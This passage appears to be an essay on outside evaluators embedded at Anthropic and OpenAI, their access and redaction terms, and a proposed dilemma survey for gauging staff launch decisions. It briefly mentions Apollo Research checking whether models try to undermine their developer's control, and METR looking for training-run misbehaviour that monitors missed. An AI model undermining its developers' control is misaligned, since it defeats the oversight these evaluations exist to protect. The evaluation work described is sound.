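All twelve frameworks scored zero on another criterion, a commitment not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. Such a commitment matters more now that some evaluators work inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. Someone who only tests the finished model can't see how staff reacted when an earlier version misbehaved.

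Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

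Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute these publicly without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have fewer rights. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Even narrow categories can cover a great deal. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. That review began before the new arrangement and is separate from it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that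 the details would have helped other developers go faster. This concern is reasonable, but readers can't check it for themselves.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. Depending on the task, its assessors may see saved versions of models from different stages of training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, as ITPro reports. Each of the four organisations has a specific job:

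- Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.
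- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo can suggest names for OpenAI's list of employees approved to talk to it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that refusal. OpenAI may withhold or redact information on grounds such as security or trade secrets, but has agreed not to do so merely because a finding is unfavourable.

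Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise in September that assessors would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that none would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale researchers had warned that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

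OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can ask the company for a statement about things they have learned informally.

The approved list is the most serious limit on studying culture. Suppose one engineer in ten knows that a manager told the team to skip a test. Twenty engineers chosen at random would include at least one who knows about 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the company approves the names, even in good faith, nobody can calculate that chance. Engineers on the list also know that their employer can probably work out who said what. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help with both problems.

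The assessors also did not set out to study how staff make decisions, with two partial exceptions. METR will report on Anthropic's practices as well as its models. Transluce plans a second assessment at OpenAI in early 2027, when it should receive information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

### A test with release dilemmas

An assessor could study these decisions more directly by giving staff the same written dilemmas. Each would describe a model, an unclear test result, a deadline and the consequences of missing it. About forty people who build, test, review and approve models would answer separately on the same afternoon. For each dilemma, they would choose to launch, launch to a few customers, hold the launch for more tests or cancel it. They would then estimate how many of their colleagues had chosen each option, and say what would happen to an engineer who held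 the launch. The executive who approves releases would also answer, and everyone else would try to predict the executive's answers.

The results could look like one of these invented examples:

| Would hold the launch | Average guess about colleagues | Expect the engineer to be backed | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 80% | 90% | Staff share a cautious answer and know it |
| 85% | 30% | 35% | Most people want to wait, but think they are in a minority |
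| 50% | 50% | 60% | Staff disagree and know it, so it matters who decides |
| 10% | 15% | 20% | Staff share a readiness to launch, which may be reckless |

An ordinary climate survey could easily miss the difference between the first two companies, because it rarely includes questions about what respondents believe others think. In the third company, the assessor should look at each team separately. If nearly all the testers would wait and nearly all the product managers would launch, each group has its own shared answer. Assessors should ignore small differences, since a result of 50 per cent from forty people could easily be off by 15 percentage points.

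In a 2012 study, Stephen Burks and Erin Krupka presented workplace ethical dilemmas to financial advisers and their corporate leaders at a large firm. They asked participants for their own opinions and also paid them for correctly matching how others had judged the same conduct. The payment gave participants a reason to report how they expected colleagues to judge it, rather than what sounded good.

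Nobody knows how accurately answers on a written test would predict what people do before a real launch, when an event is scheduled and an executive is waiting. Nearly all airline pilots could correctly write that they should abandon an unstable approach, but they continue most of them. To find out, an assessor would need to repeat the test every year and compare the answers with what the company did in similar cases.

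A company could cheat by choosing easy dilemmas, inviting only staff it trusted, or teaching everyone the approved answers the week before. An outside assessor could prevent much of this by writing the dilemmas, choosing participants at random and adding new dilemmas each year. If staff agreed almost perfectly on the familiar dilemmas but disagreed widely on the new ones, they had probably been coached. It would also help to ask staff what the company would actually do, since training mostly teaches them what it should do.

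Individual answers should stay with the assessor, because employees who think their manager can identify them will give the answer least likely to get them into trouble. At Boeing, the 2024 panel found that staff doubted that the company's reporting system was anonymous. In a group of forty, a person's team and seniority may be enough to identify them, so the assessor should not publish results for very small teams.

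A company rewarded for high agreement could raise its score by getting rid of people who disagree. It is safer to reward how accurately people predict their colleagues' answers, because they can do this without agreeing with them.
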